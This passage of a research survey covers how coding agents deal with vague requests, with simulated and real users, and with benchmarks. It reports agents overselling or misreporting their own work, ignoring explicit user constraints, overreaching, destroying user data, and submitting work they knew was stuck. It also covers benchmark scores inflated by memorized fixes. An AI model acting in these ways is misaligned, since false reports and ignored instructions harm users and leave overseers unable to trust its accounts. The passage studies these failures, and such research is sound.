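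Better software around a model can also improve its questions. Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, used one agent to spot missing information and another to write the code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in OpenHands, this raised the share of underspecified issues solved from 61.2 to 69.4 per cent. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that this approach still misses many necessary questions because it leaves the decision to the model. CONTRA instead collects many possible questions and filters out the unnecessary ones, and it beat *Ask or Assume?* with all four models tested.

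### HiL-Bench: gaps that appear during the work

Gaps in a request may not become apparent until the agent is halfway through the job. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 tasks with such gaps, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. Each task has three to five "blockers", which are missing, ambiguous or contradictory pieces of information. One database task asks for a count of "quick pit stops" without saying how short a quick stop is. Claude Opus 4.6 found 11 per cent of the blockers in the database tasks when given only the task description, and 61 per cent when it could also explore the database.

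The agent sends questions to a fixed model, Llama 3.3 70B. This model returns the stored answer if the question addresses a blocker, and the words "irrelevant question" if it doesn't. The score combines precision, the share of questions that address a blocker, with recall, the share of blockers that the questions resolve:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

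An agent that resolves four of five blockers by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80 per cent, a precision of 8 per cent and a score of only 14.5 per cent.

All four models ran in the same harness, SWE-Agent, so the comparison isolates the model. A task counts as solved if one of three attempts succeeds.

| Domain and model | Solved, full information | Solved, had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
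|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databases, Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 54.3 | 57.5 |
| Databases, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59.2 | 35.6 | 44.5 |
| Databases, GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 54.3 | 32.1 |
| Databases, GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 55.3 | 22.3 |
| Software, Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1 | 9.4 | 34.6 | 26.3 | 29.9 |
| Software, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7 | 5.3 | 36.2 | 47.5 | 41.1 |
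| Software, GPT-5.4 | 67.3 | 1.3 | 27.0 | 52.3 | 35.6 |
| Software, GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3 | 2.0 | 23.5 | 56.5 | 33.2 |

On database work, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 performed similarly when they had all the information, but Opus resolved nearly three times as many blockers when some was missing. The contrast was weaker in software, where Opus asked more irrelevant questions and had the lowest Ask-F1 of the four models. It still solved the most tasks, about 14 of 150 compared with two for GPT-5.4. All these success rates are low because an agent that resolves three of a task's four blockers still fails the task.

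Trinh and colleagues also had a language model classify more than 3,600 failures. The GPT models mostly failed by acting on wrong beliefs without noticing that anything was missing. In 45 per cent of Opus's failures in one category, Opus wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted the work anyway. They conclude that each model family fails in a consistent way. The failure types support this conclusion better than the asking scores, which ranked Opus first in one domain and last in the other.

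The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. It received a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed a blocker, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a further reward for the share of blockers it found. Its questions improved and it solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its performance on software tasks. This is direct evidence that rewards can train a model to ask questions, but it doesn't show what OpenAI or Anthropic rewarded.

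### UserSWE: users who are vague or wrong

Real users can be vague or insist on the wrong cause of a bug, and *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) simulates such users in 72 bug-fixing tasks. The simulated user describes the symptom clearly or vaguely, and may also suggest a cause. For example, when exported dates come out a day early, one simulated user says only that "the export looks off", while another insists that the timezone is fine and the template is to blame. Some mistaken users accept a reasoned explanation, while more stubborn ones demand evidence from a test or the code.

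The mix of users in the test comes from 13,530 real sessions with a company's internal coding assistant. About 53 per cent of those sessions opened with a clear symptom and no suggested cause, and only 19 per cent opened with both a clear symptom and the correct cause. In the test, the user's manner changes from turn to turn in a sequence fixed in advance, so every agent meets the same user.

Tests run after every turn. If an agent solves a task after $k$ turns out of a maximum of $K$, it scores

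$$\frac{K + 1 - k}{K}$$

and if it never solves the task it scores 0. A turn in which the agent changes no code counts as half a turn, which puts a price on questions. When $K$ is 5, solving the task at once scores 1.0, asking first and then solving it scores 0.9, and solving it on the second attempt scores 0.8. If a wrong guess costs just one extra turn, asking therefore pays only when the guess is more likely than not to be wrong. Someone whose mistakes reach customers would want a question much sooner.

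Wu and colleagues tested eleven agents, including these six:

| Model and harness | Solved in 1 turn | Within 4 turns | Within 8 turns | Score and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 25.0% | 76.4% | 80.6% | 0.64 (0.55–0.72) |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 31.9% | 66.7% | 76.4% | 0.59 (0.50–0.68) |
| Grok-4.6, Claude Code | 18.1% | 66.7% | 80.6% | 0.57 (0.49–0.65) |
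| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 12.5% | 70.8% | 81.9% | 0.56 (0.48–0.64) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 16.7% | 61.1% | 70.8% | 0.50 (0.41–0.59) |
| Kimi-K3, Kimi Code | 18.1% | 44.4% | 56.9% | 0.39 (0.30–0.49) |

Fable 5.1 solved 23 tasks in one turn and Astra solved 9, but by the eighth turn Astra had solved 59 and Fable 55. As in Asuka-Bench, the ranking depends on how many corrections a user is willing to make. Fable refused some tasks, which count as unsolved. Astra's slow start would fit OpenAI's description of a model that asks more questions, but would fit slower debugging equally well. Only 17 of the 55 pairs of agents differed reliably in score, and the agents often have different harnesses as well as different models.

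How the user wrote also affected the scores. On the 50 tasks with a single issue, Astra scored 0.66 with a user who was always clear and correct and 0.58 with a more realistic one. Opus 5 fell only from 0.69 to 0.67. Across all 72 tasks, Fable scored 0.66 when the user opened with a clear symptom and 0.39 when the opening was vague, while DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash scored 0.52 with clear openings and 0.60 with vague ones. Only 17 tasks had vague openings, and these two models are the extremes among eleven, so the contrast is probably exaggerated. Still, a user who writes careful bug reports and one who types "the export looks off" may get quite different results from the same two models.

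### Whether simulated users resemble real ones

Most of these tests replace the person with a program. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) checked that substitution on customer-service tasks, such as returning an order. They kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate was 67 per cent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 76 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

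They then recruited people to play the customer in 18 tasks, ranging from ones the agent had never completed with a simulated customer to ones it had always completed. With American participants, success rates differed from the simulated ones by an average of 15 percentage points across the difficulty levels. On tasks that had failed in all five simulated runs, the agent succeeded with 31 per cent of people. Some of that gap would appear even if the simulated runs were repeated, because some tasks fail five times through bad luck. Bad luck can't explain the opposite error on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60 per cent, where the agent succeeded with only 39 per cent of people.

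The agent also did worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39 per cent) than with speakers of Standard American English (51 per cent), and the simulation predicted its results less accurately for the first group. Tests that simulate users with only one style of English may therefore miss differences between real users.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a larger study run at about the same time, supports much of this criticism. It compared 451 people with 31 simulators on 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated customers were too cooperative and gave too much information at the start. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course without objecting, unlike real people. On a 0-to-100 scale of resemblance to real users, the best simulator scored 76, while groups of people compared with one another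 scored about 93.

Part of the error that Seshadri and colleagues found may be ordinary variation between people, which weakens the objection somewhat. Zhou and colleagues found that success rates differed by about 8 points between two groups of people, compared with about 10 to 22 points between people and the simulators in their main table. They recommend keeping simulators but checking them against people.

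Neither study involved programming, but the problem they describe could distort comparisons between coding models. If simulated users answer every question promptly and fully, a model that asks many questions will benefit more than it would with busy colleagues. Tests with stored answers, like HiL-Bench, are repeatable, but their user never gets annoyed or gives a wrong answer. UserSWE includes mistaken users, and people reviewed the messages for plausibility. That review is a weaker check than having developers do the same tasks with the same agents and comparing the outcomes. UnderSpecBench avoids the issue because its main scores depend only on what the agent did to the system.

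### Careful to one user, obstructive to another

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete three old branches from a repository, and the agent notices that one contains work nobody has merged. It estimates a 10 per cent chance that somebody still needs that branch, so it stops and asks. Whether this was sensible depends on the user:

| User | Cost of the question | Cost of a wrong deletion | Average cost of guessing | Cheaper choice |
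|---|---|---|---|---|
| A release engineer watching the agent work | 2 minutes | 4 hours | 24 minutes | Ask |
| A lone developer with a recent backup | 2 minutes | 5 minutes | 30 seconds | Go ahead |
| A release engineer who left the job running overnight | 8 hours | 4 hours | 24 minutes | Go ahead |

The agent's question would seem careful to the engineer who was watching but obstructive to the lone developer. For the engineer who went home, it would be even better if the agent deleted the two merged branches and reported that it had kept the third. An agent gets no specific credit for this in any of the scores above, although a sensible colleague would often do the same.

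Requests for permission irritate people for a similar reason. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* cites Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93 per cent of them. If a request helps only when the user refuses, it is worthwhile only when a mistake would do more than about 14 times as much harm as the interruption. Deleting a production database would easily do that much harm, but renaming a variable rarely would. Users who approve from habit also get less protection from each request, however serious the risk.

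Lucky guesses also make users feel understood. An agent that guesses right on eight tasks in ten may get credit for all eight, while an agent that always asks gets the same eight right but interrupts the user on all ten. The user will probably prefer the guesser if the two wrong guesses each took a minute to undo, but would rather have answered the questions if a wrong guess deleted a branch with unmerged work.

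## Records of real coding sessions

Coding agents keep a transcript of each session, with the user's messages, the agent's replies and every command and edit. Some developers publish theirs, so researchers can read what real users typed after each piece of work and see how they reacted when the agent misread them, without having to simulate users.

### How a session becomes data

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects transcripts through Entire.io, a free tool that developers install alongside their coding agent. The tool saves each transcript to a separate branch of the project and links it to the commit (the saved set of code changes) that the session produced. It also records whether the human or the agent wrote each committed line. The researchers search GitHub for public projects that use the tool and download the logs.

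By September 2026 the collection held almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 projects, with over 229,000 user prompts. About 69 per cent of the sessions come from Claude Code, and about 16 per cent come from Entire.io's own project. All the users chose to publish their logs, and the collection contains no private company code.

Some of the worst sessions are missing too. If a user gives up and throws the work away, there is no commit and so no published log. A language model rated the success of each logged session, and the average was 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if abandoned sessions made up 20 per cent of the total and scored zero, the average would be 58.6.

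### Pushback as a sign of a missed wish

A log doesn't record what the user had in mind, so researchers look for pushback, which Baumann and colleagues sort into three kinds. For the slow export button, "no, I meant the invoice export" would be a correction, "put it back the way it was" a rejection, and "it still takes 12 seconds" a failure report. Only the correction clearly shows that the agent misread the request. When a user reports a failure, the agent may have understood the request but coded it badly.

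Pushback can also occur when the agent has done nothing wrong. A change of mind, such as "on second thought, skip the tests", counts as a correction under the instructions for classifying messages. And some misunderstandings produce no pushback because the user fixes the code by hand.

The labels contain errors. Two people agreed on whether a message was pushback for 94 per cent of messages. The small language model that labelled the whole collection matched the human labels on 79 per cent of 100 test messages, and on 67 per cent when it also had to identify the kind of pushback. Small differences in pushback rates between groups of sessions therefore mean little.

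### What the SWE-chat logs contain

In Claude Code sessions, users pushed back after 45.7 per cent of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5 per cent. The combined share, about half of all turns, stayed fairly stable from January to September. Yet 87.5 per cent of all the logged sessions got a success rating of 50 or more, so much of the pushback seems to be ordinary steering towards an acceptable result.

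Some interruptions may show the software working as intended. Agents presented a finished plan in 0.1 per cent of all their tool calls, but in 14.7 per cent of the last calls before an interruption. These users saw what the agent planned to do and stopped it before it changed any code.

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3 per cent of turns. Annotators judged more than half of the first instructions in a sample of SWE-chat sessions incomplete, so that rate looks low, although many later turns need no question. The count also appears to include only questions asked through Claude Code's dedicated question tool, not those in ordinary replies.

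Baumann and colleagues measured how much of the agents' code people kept by replaying every edit in order and comparing the result with the commit. They found that 59.4 per cent of the lines the agents wrote survived. Users deleted most of the rest, and in 92 of 100 such deletions checked, the deleted code did not reappear in the commit in any form. The survival figure in the first release, in April, was 44.3 per cent. Agents may have improved since then, but the two figures also describe different populations, because the number of projects more than tripled and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85 to 69 per cent.

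Deleted code is weak evidence that the agent misread the user's intent, because a user may ask for three versions of a page and keep one. Surviving code doesn't prove that the agent understood, either. In sessions where the agent wrote more than 99 per cent of the committed code, 65 per cent of its lines survived, but Baumann and colleagues point out that those users may have checked less.

They also classified how users behaved in each session. "Expert nitpickers" keep the same goal and correct the details, "vague requesters" leave most decisions to the agent, and "mind changers" change the goal partway through. Nitpickers were the most common, even in sessions where the agent wrote nearly everything. Mind changers accounted for 4.6 per cent of those sessions and 8.0 per cent of the others.

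A user's type depends partly on the user and partly on the session. A user's type in a given session matched their most frequent type about three-quarters of the time. Nitpickers will probably push back more than vague requesters on the same work, so a model popular with nitpickers would look worse in the logs.

### Seven ways to fail a user

Counting pushback shows how often users object, but not what they object to. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) read the objections in 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects, dated September 2024 to April 2026. They took 5,785 sessions from the early SWE-chat data and the other 14,789 from chat histories that developers had exported to text files with a tool called SpecStory and published with their code.

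GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole, because a complaint in the eighth message may make sense only given an instruction in the third. It extracted 29,896 possible breakdowns, each with quotations from the log. Many of these were based only on the model's judgment of how the agent should behave, with no sign that the developer minded. Others were failures that the log couldn't confirm, such as not running a command that the agent may have run outside the recorded chat.

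A second pass removed claims that the quotations did not support, which left 16,118 episodes. Two people checked 200 of these and judged 93 per cent to be genuine. Tang and colleagues also tested a looser second pass. It let through more episodes, but 27 of the 30 they inspected were false.

GPT-5.4 then labelled the form of each episode. The table shows the percentage of episodes with each form, separately for agents in a code editor, such as Cursor, and agents in a command-line window, such as Claude Code. An episode can have more than one form, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

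| Form of breakdown | All | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violates an explicit constraint | 38.33 | 32.26 | 49.49 |
| Misreads what the developer wanted | 26.95 | 28.39 | 24.31 |
| Misreports its own work | 22.58 | 20.36 | 26.66 |
| Writes faulty code | 17.82 | 22.89 | 8.49 |
| Misdiagnoses the project or the problem | 11.56 | 12.78 | 9.30 |
| Does more than was asked (overreach) | 10.20 | 11.50 | 7.80 |
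| Runs malformed commands | 2.87 | 2.09 | 4.32 |

In one case of misread intent, a developer asked, "could we paginate?" The agent built infinite scroll, which loads more items as the user moves down the page, and described it as pagination. When the developer asked how to get to the next page, the agent replied that there was no need to navigate manually. The agent's reading was defensible, since both designs load a long list in portions, but the developer evidently expected page controls. In 44 per cent of the misread-intent episodes, the developer had left something important unspecified.

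Violated constraints are a different problem, because the developer has already said what they want. Agents kept asking for confirmation after users told them not to. One user asked for a minimal database change to allow empty values in a single column, and the agent turned it into a full migration workflow. Tang and colleagues attribute 74 per cent of these episodes to the agent failing to follow an instruction it had clearly received.

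By this count, developers objected to broken constraints about 1.4 times as often as to misread intent. When a programmer complains that a model "doesn't get what I mean", the model may well have ignored something the programmer wrote. But the ratio probably overstates the difference, because people tend to protest when an agent breaks a rule they have just given it, whereas they may quietly rewrite a slightly wrong design.

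The boundary between a violated constraint and a failure to understand intent isn't always clear either. Tang and colleagues' main example of a violated constraint is an agent that changed a login system's settings in a way that destroyed user data, then proposed changes that would have deleted it again. They say the agent should have inferred the constraint once the loss was visible, so a reader could reasonably call this a failure to understand intent. The model's labels for the form of a breakdown matched the human labels in 84 per cent of a test sample.

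Overreach often begins with a developer's question. One developer asked why the second slide of a presentation was in landscape format, and the agent changed the slides to a different shape, though the developer had wanted landscape. About 39 per cent of overreach episodes also count as misread intent. OpenAI's suggested prompt tells GPT-6 Astra to treat "can you..." as an instruction to do the work. This could encourage mistakes like the one with the slides if the model applied the rule to other questions.

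In a typical case of misreporting, a developer asked an agent to check item by item that a task was complete. The agent reported that all ten parts were in place and the feature worked. When the developer tried the feature, it failed with a database error because a column was missing. In 28 per cent of the misreporting episodes, the agent also violated a constraint, for example by claiming to have met a condition when the evidence showed otherwise.

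Most of these breakdowns only wasted time and reduced users' trust. Tang and colleagues found damage to the code or another system in about 8.5 per cent of the 16,118 episodes, and damage that was hard to reverse in 11 episodes. The log showed a resolution in only 9 per cent of episodes, usually because the agent fixed the problem after the user objected. Agents corrected themselves in 3 per cent of those cases.

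### Fewer breakdowns, more of them about ignored instructions

Between February 2025 and April 2026, breakdowns fell by roughly 0.8 per 100 user messages each month. Violated constraints and false reports made up a growing share of them, while the shares of faulty code, wrong diagnoses and overreach shrank.

Broken constraints can become less frequent even as they make up a larger share of breakdowns. Suppose breakdowns fall from 12 to 6 per 100 messages, while the share that involve a broken constraint rises from 30 to 45 per cent. Broken constraints then fall from 3.6 to 2.7 per 100 messages, but when something does go wrong, it is more likely than before to involve one.

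Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code and finished tasks more than obeying constraints or reporting honestly, which are harder to measure. This would be consistent with a reward based only on whether the code passes its tests. The logs can't confirm their suggestion because they contain no information about training.

The overall decline in breakdowns may partly reflect a shift toward command-line sessions in the later months. These sessions had 5.1 breakdowns per 100 user messages, compared with 13.2 in editors, so the shift alone would have lowered the combined rate. The rise in the share of violated constraints is better supported, because it appears separately in both settings. False reports also trended upward in each setting, but the increase is statistically clear only when the two are combined.

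### Editor and command line

Violated constraints made up half of the breakdowns on the command line and a third of those in editors. Complaints about faulty code were nearly three times as common in editors as on the command line. Damage done by command-line agents was also more likely to affect the state of the project or an outside service, such as a live website, and less likely to be confined to the code.

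These differences do not establish that command-line agents are worse at following instructions. Tang and colleagues warn against reading the differences causally, because the two groups also used different agents for different tasks, and the command-line sessions are mostly recent. As a partial check, they compared editor and command-line sessions only within the SpecStory data. Violated constraints still made up a larger share on the command line (44.75 per cent), but the gap was smaller.

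Users' actions outside the chat could also contribute. Someone working in an editor has the code open and can fix a small mistake without mentioning it to the model, while someone who has delegated a long job usually has to describe what is wrong.

### Why ordinary logs don't rank models

The best study of how agents misread real users, by Tang and colleagues, doesn't compare models, so it doesn't show whether Claude misreads users less often than GPT. SpecStory's exports don't record which model was in use, and Claude models produced 94.9 per cent of the annotated responses in the study's SWE-chat data.

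Even a log with a good mix of models would be hard to interpret, because users choose which model to use for which work. In SWE-chat, pushback reached 74 per cent for work on user interfaces. Suppose two equally good models both have pushback rates of 74 per cent on interfaces and 40 per cent on everything else. If people use one of them for interfaces 60 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent of the time, their overall rates will be about 60 and 47 per cent. The first model would seem to misunderstand people more, but only because they used it for more interface work.

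The research group Transluce publishes rates by model. Its *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used Claude Opus 5 to check SWE-chat transcripts for overselling, which means telling the user that work is more complete or better tested than the evidence supports. Opus 5 found overselling in 34.7 per cent of sessions, and severe cases in 1.8 per cent. It compared the agent's claims with the output of the agent's tools, so it could catch false reports that the user never noticed.

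| Model | Sessions | Sessions with overselling |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37 | 62.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 101 | 54.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 487 | 39.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 166 | 34.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3,741 | 34.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46 | 17.4% |

Transluce warns that comparisons between these models are unreliable because each worked on a different, non-random set of tasks, so the apparently steady progress from small and old models to large and new ones may not be real. Rates can vary widely between sets of sessions. The same judge found overselling in 5.7 per cent of sessions by Transluce's staff, about a sixth of the SWE-chat rate, while the highest and lowest rates in the table differ by less than a factor of four. The table also has no models from other companies.

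Arena avoids this problem in its Agent Arena by assigning models at random, though much of the work there isn't programming. The alternative is to give the job from a recorded session to several models.

### Replaying a session with another model

To replay a session with a different agent, a person or a program has to decide what the user would have said to it, because the user's old messages may not fit. If the user wrote "don't commit yet" because the original agent had committed too early, the message makes no sense to an agent that waited.

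In *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 109 tasks from 11,260 recorded sessions. After each of the coding model's turns, a language model playing the user either stayed silent or sent a message, based on what the original user had asked for and when. The researchers counted the simulated user's corrections, treating a hint that something was wrong as a fifth of a correction. Seven coding models each worked on every task twice in the same harness, OpenCode.

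| Model | Runs that succeeded | Corrections per run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 1.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 1.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 1.59 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 1.53 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52% | 1.54 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 1.76 |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 40% | 2.17 |

Success and corrections have a correlation of -0.92, and Wu, Zhao and colleagues conclude that stronger models need less steering. Most of this correlation comes from the models at the extremes. The four models from GPT-5.5 to GLM-5.1 needed almost the same number of corrections, and the two GLM models needed slightly fewer than the two that had higher success.

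GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 tied on both measures. For this pair at least, that counts against the idea that Claude models generally need less correction than equally capable GPT models. However, the method works best when the user's goals are clear, and Wu, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it covers ambiguous tasks poorly. A difference in understanding intent would be most likely to appear on those tasks.

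Their simulated user also has to keep to the content and order of the original messages. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) instead works out from the recording what the user wanted, what would satisfy each wish and what prompted the user to raise it. Its simulated user complains about an early commit, for example, only if the new agent makes one.

To check that the simulated user was realistic, the researchers replayed 89 sessions with two agents, one told to repeat the actions that had annoyed the original user and the other told to avoid them. The second agent should do better with a realistic user, and it did better on 52 tasks and worse on 23. However, in about half of the replays, the simulated user asked for extra work that the real user never requested.

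Kim and colleagues then ran five models in OpenCode on 58 of the SWE-Together tasks. The score combines $s$, the percentage of the user's goals that the agent met, with the number of follow-up messages from the real user ($n_{\text{real}}$) and the simulated one ($n_{\text{sim}}$):

$$\text{score} = s \times \frac{n_{\text{real}} + 1}{n_{\text{sim}} + 1}$$

Suppose an agent meets 80 per cent of the goals in a session where the real user sent five follow-up messages. It scores 120 if the simulated user needs three, and 60 if the simulated user needs seven. The table gives each model's average score, then its rank for detailed and for brief opening requests.

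| Model | Score | Rank, detailed request (26 tasks) | Rank, brief request (32 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.6 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 78.0 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 77.2 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 71.7 | 2 | 4 |
| Kimi K3 | 66.2 | 5 | 5 |

As in UserSWE, which model does best depends partly on how the user writes. With detailed requests, the models met similar numbers of goals, but the GPT models needed fewer messages. With brief requests, the Claude models met more goals. GPT-6 Sol ranked first on tasks where all the user's wishes applied regardless of what happened during the work, but fourth on tasks where some applied only in particular situations, such as after a failed test.

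This is the most direct evidence in the session studies that Claude models handle unstated intent better, but it is weak. Each model attempted each task once, so a few lucky runs could change how the models rank on a group of about 30 tasks. The recordings may also favour Claude. SWE-chat supplied more of the SWE-Together tasks than any other source, and most of its early sessions came from Claude Code. Kim and colleagues assume that users accepted whatever they didn't object to, so some of the goals may reflect how Claude did the job. That would matter most for brief requests, where more of the requirements come from the later conversation.

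The overall ranking matches Agent Arena's on nine of the ten pairs of models, all except GPT-6 Luna and Kimi K3. This is reassuring because Arena's users are real, but with only five models, some of the agreement could be due to chance.

Kim and colleagues also let 16 users replay sessions of their own. Each participant predicted how three agents would rank, read replays of up to three turns with the agents' names hidden, and ranked them again. Fourteen changed their ranking and ten changed their first choice. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol did worse than participants had predicted, and the smaller models did better. Twelve concluded that a smaller, cheaper model was enough for their session. Half said they noticed differences in how the agents worked with the user. One of them liked an agent because it paid attention to their comments, while a rival agent went on making suggestions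 of its own.

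## Benchmark scores compared with accepted work

Most published comparisons of coding models are benchmark scores, which involve no user. Model makers advertise new releases with these scores, but programmers complain that two models with equal scores feel different to use. How surprising this is depends on what the scores measure and whether higher-scoring models produce more work that people accept.

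### How the benchmarks score a task

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each based on a resolved issue (a bug report or a request) from one of 12 open-source Python projects. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the model receives the issue text and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed, while the rest already pass and should continue to do so. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

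SWE-Bench Pro applies the same method to longer tasks and has 731 in its public part. Terminal-Bench covers command-line work such as configuring a network or analysing data. Each task has its own isolated environment, a human-verified solution, and tests that check what the agent did. Its leaderboard ranks pairs of agent and model, which is useful because the same model can score differently with different agents. On version 2.1, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4 per cent in Codex and 78.2 per cent in Terminus 2, Terminal-Bench's own harness.

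Hidden tests don't measure many things a user would notice, such as a needless rewrite or a false final report. An agent that stops to ask a question fails the task because nobody is there to answer.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave documentation as another example in *Research update towards reconciling slowdown with time horizons* (2025). A program can't easily test whether documentation is good. METR added that training models on automatically scored tasks might make them better at those tasks than at the rest of the job, in which case the scores would overstate how useful they are.

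### Why OpenAI abandoned two benchmarks

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other companies to do the same. It had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4 per cent).

In 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, the tests required one particular implementation. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so many correct solutions fail. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features outside the description. For example, the original fix for one mathematics library resolved three issues. The task description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three.

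A model can pass tests like these if it memorized the original fix during training, and OpenAI found signs of memorization in every leading model it examined. GPT-5.2's reasoning on one task included the software version that had introduced a parameter the tests required. Claude Opus 4.5 could reproduce a comment from one of the original fixes word for word.

This kind of memory looks just like skill at reading intent, since the model supplies something the request left out. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 95.0 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, according to figures collected by R&D World (2026). That score leaves about 25 failures, so Fable must have passed at least 57 of the 82 flawed tasks. It may have solved some of them by reasoning, but memory is a likelier explanation for others.

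OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that too and withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken. A review assisted by AI agents flagged 200 tasks, and human engineers flagged 249. Some prompts omit requirements that nobody could reasonably infer, and some tests are so weak that an incomplete fix passes. Leading scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. Anthropic has since reported 89.9 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, well above the roughly 70 per cent of tasks that OpenAI considers sound.

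Terminal-Bench's maintainers keep changing its tasks. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* lists five versions of the benchmark between May 2025 and August 2026. For version 4.0, the maintainers removed eight tasks, including two that the newest models always solved, two that models refused to attempt and two with public solutions. They also repaired 19 others, some of which had unclear instructions.

### Would a maintainer merge the code?

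The maintainers of an open-source project decide which pull requests (proposed code changes) to merge. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers were not told whether a human or a model had written each change. They either accepted it or asked for revisions and gave a reason.

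To find out how strict the maintainers were, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of these, so METR divided every model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34 per cent of its changes accepted would score 50 after this adjustment.

Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. The acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test scores. The reasons for rejection ranged from wordy code that ignored the project's standards to changes that broke other code or did not solve the reported problem.

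In the study, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 come close to the situation programmers describe. They did about equally well on the tests, with 61 and 63 passing changes for the maintainers to review, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models. METR also estimated the length of task each model could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a person. This was 39 minutes for GPT-5 and 50 minutes for Sonnet 4.5 when judged by the tests, but 2 minutes and 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers.

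These estimates are rough, and both models are now old. Code quality also depends only partly on understanding intent. Still, an agent can learn a project's conventions by reading the surrounding code, and a maintainer who has to point them out will feel that the agent missed something obvious. METR cautions that each agent had a single attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after review. It expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems.

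Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has since built a benchmark based on whether a maintainer would merge the agent's code. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks written with the maintainers of 36 projects. The task descriptions are a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, because the agent is supposed to infer what the maintainer wants. A solution scores zero if it has any fault that would stop a merge, which can include changes to unrelated files.

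In one task, the agent has to send all of a program's warnings through a new logging function. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error output. The program prints the same text either way, but the maintainer would reject the change because redirecting the function's output later would move only the first line of these warnings.

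By July 2026, programmers could find several quite different estimates of how much better Fable 5 was than Opus 4.8. The figures below are percentages. The first three rows come from the system cards that R&D World compares, the fourth from Terminal-Bench's July release, and the last from Lu and colleagues and The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*.

| Benchmark | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Difference |
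|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88.6 | 95.0 | 6.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 69.2 | 80.0 | 10.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 82.7 | 84.3 | 1.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 21.1 | 33.8 | 12.7 |
| FrontierCode, hardest tasks | 13.4 | 29.3 | 15.9 |

The gap on Terminal-Bench 2.1 is small partly because of safety measures. In about one in five Fable runs, Opus 4.8 took over after a safety refusal.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

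On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended the model for everyone because it could not check nationality in real time. Access returned on 1 July.

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) uses the suspension as a natural experiment. Developers normally choose their own models, so comparing two models also means comparing two groups of people. But the government's order took the model away from everyone at once, while the developers and their projects stayed the same.

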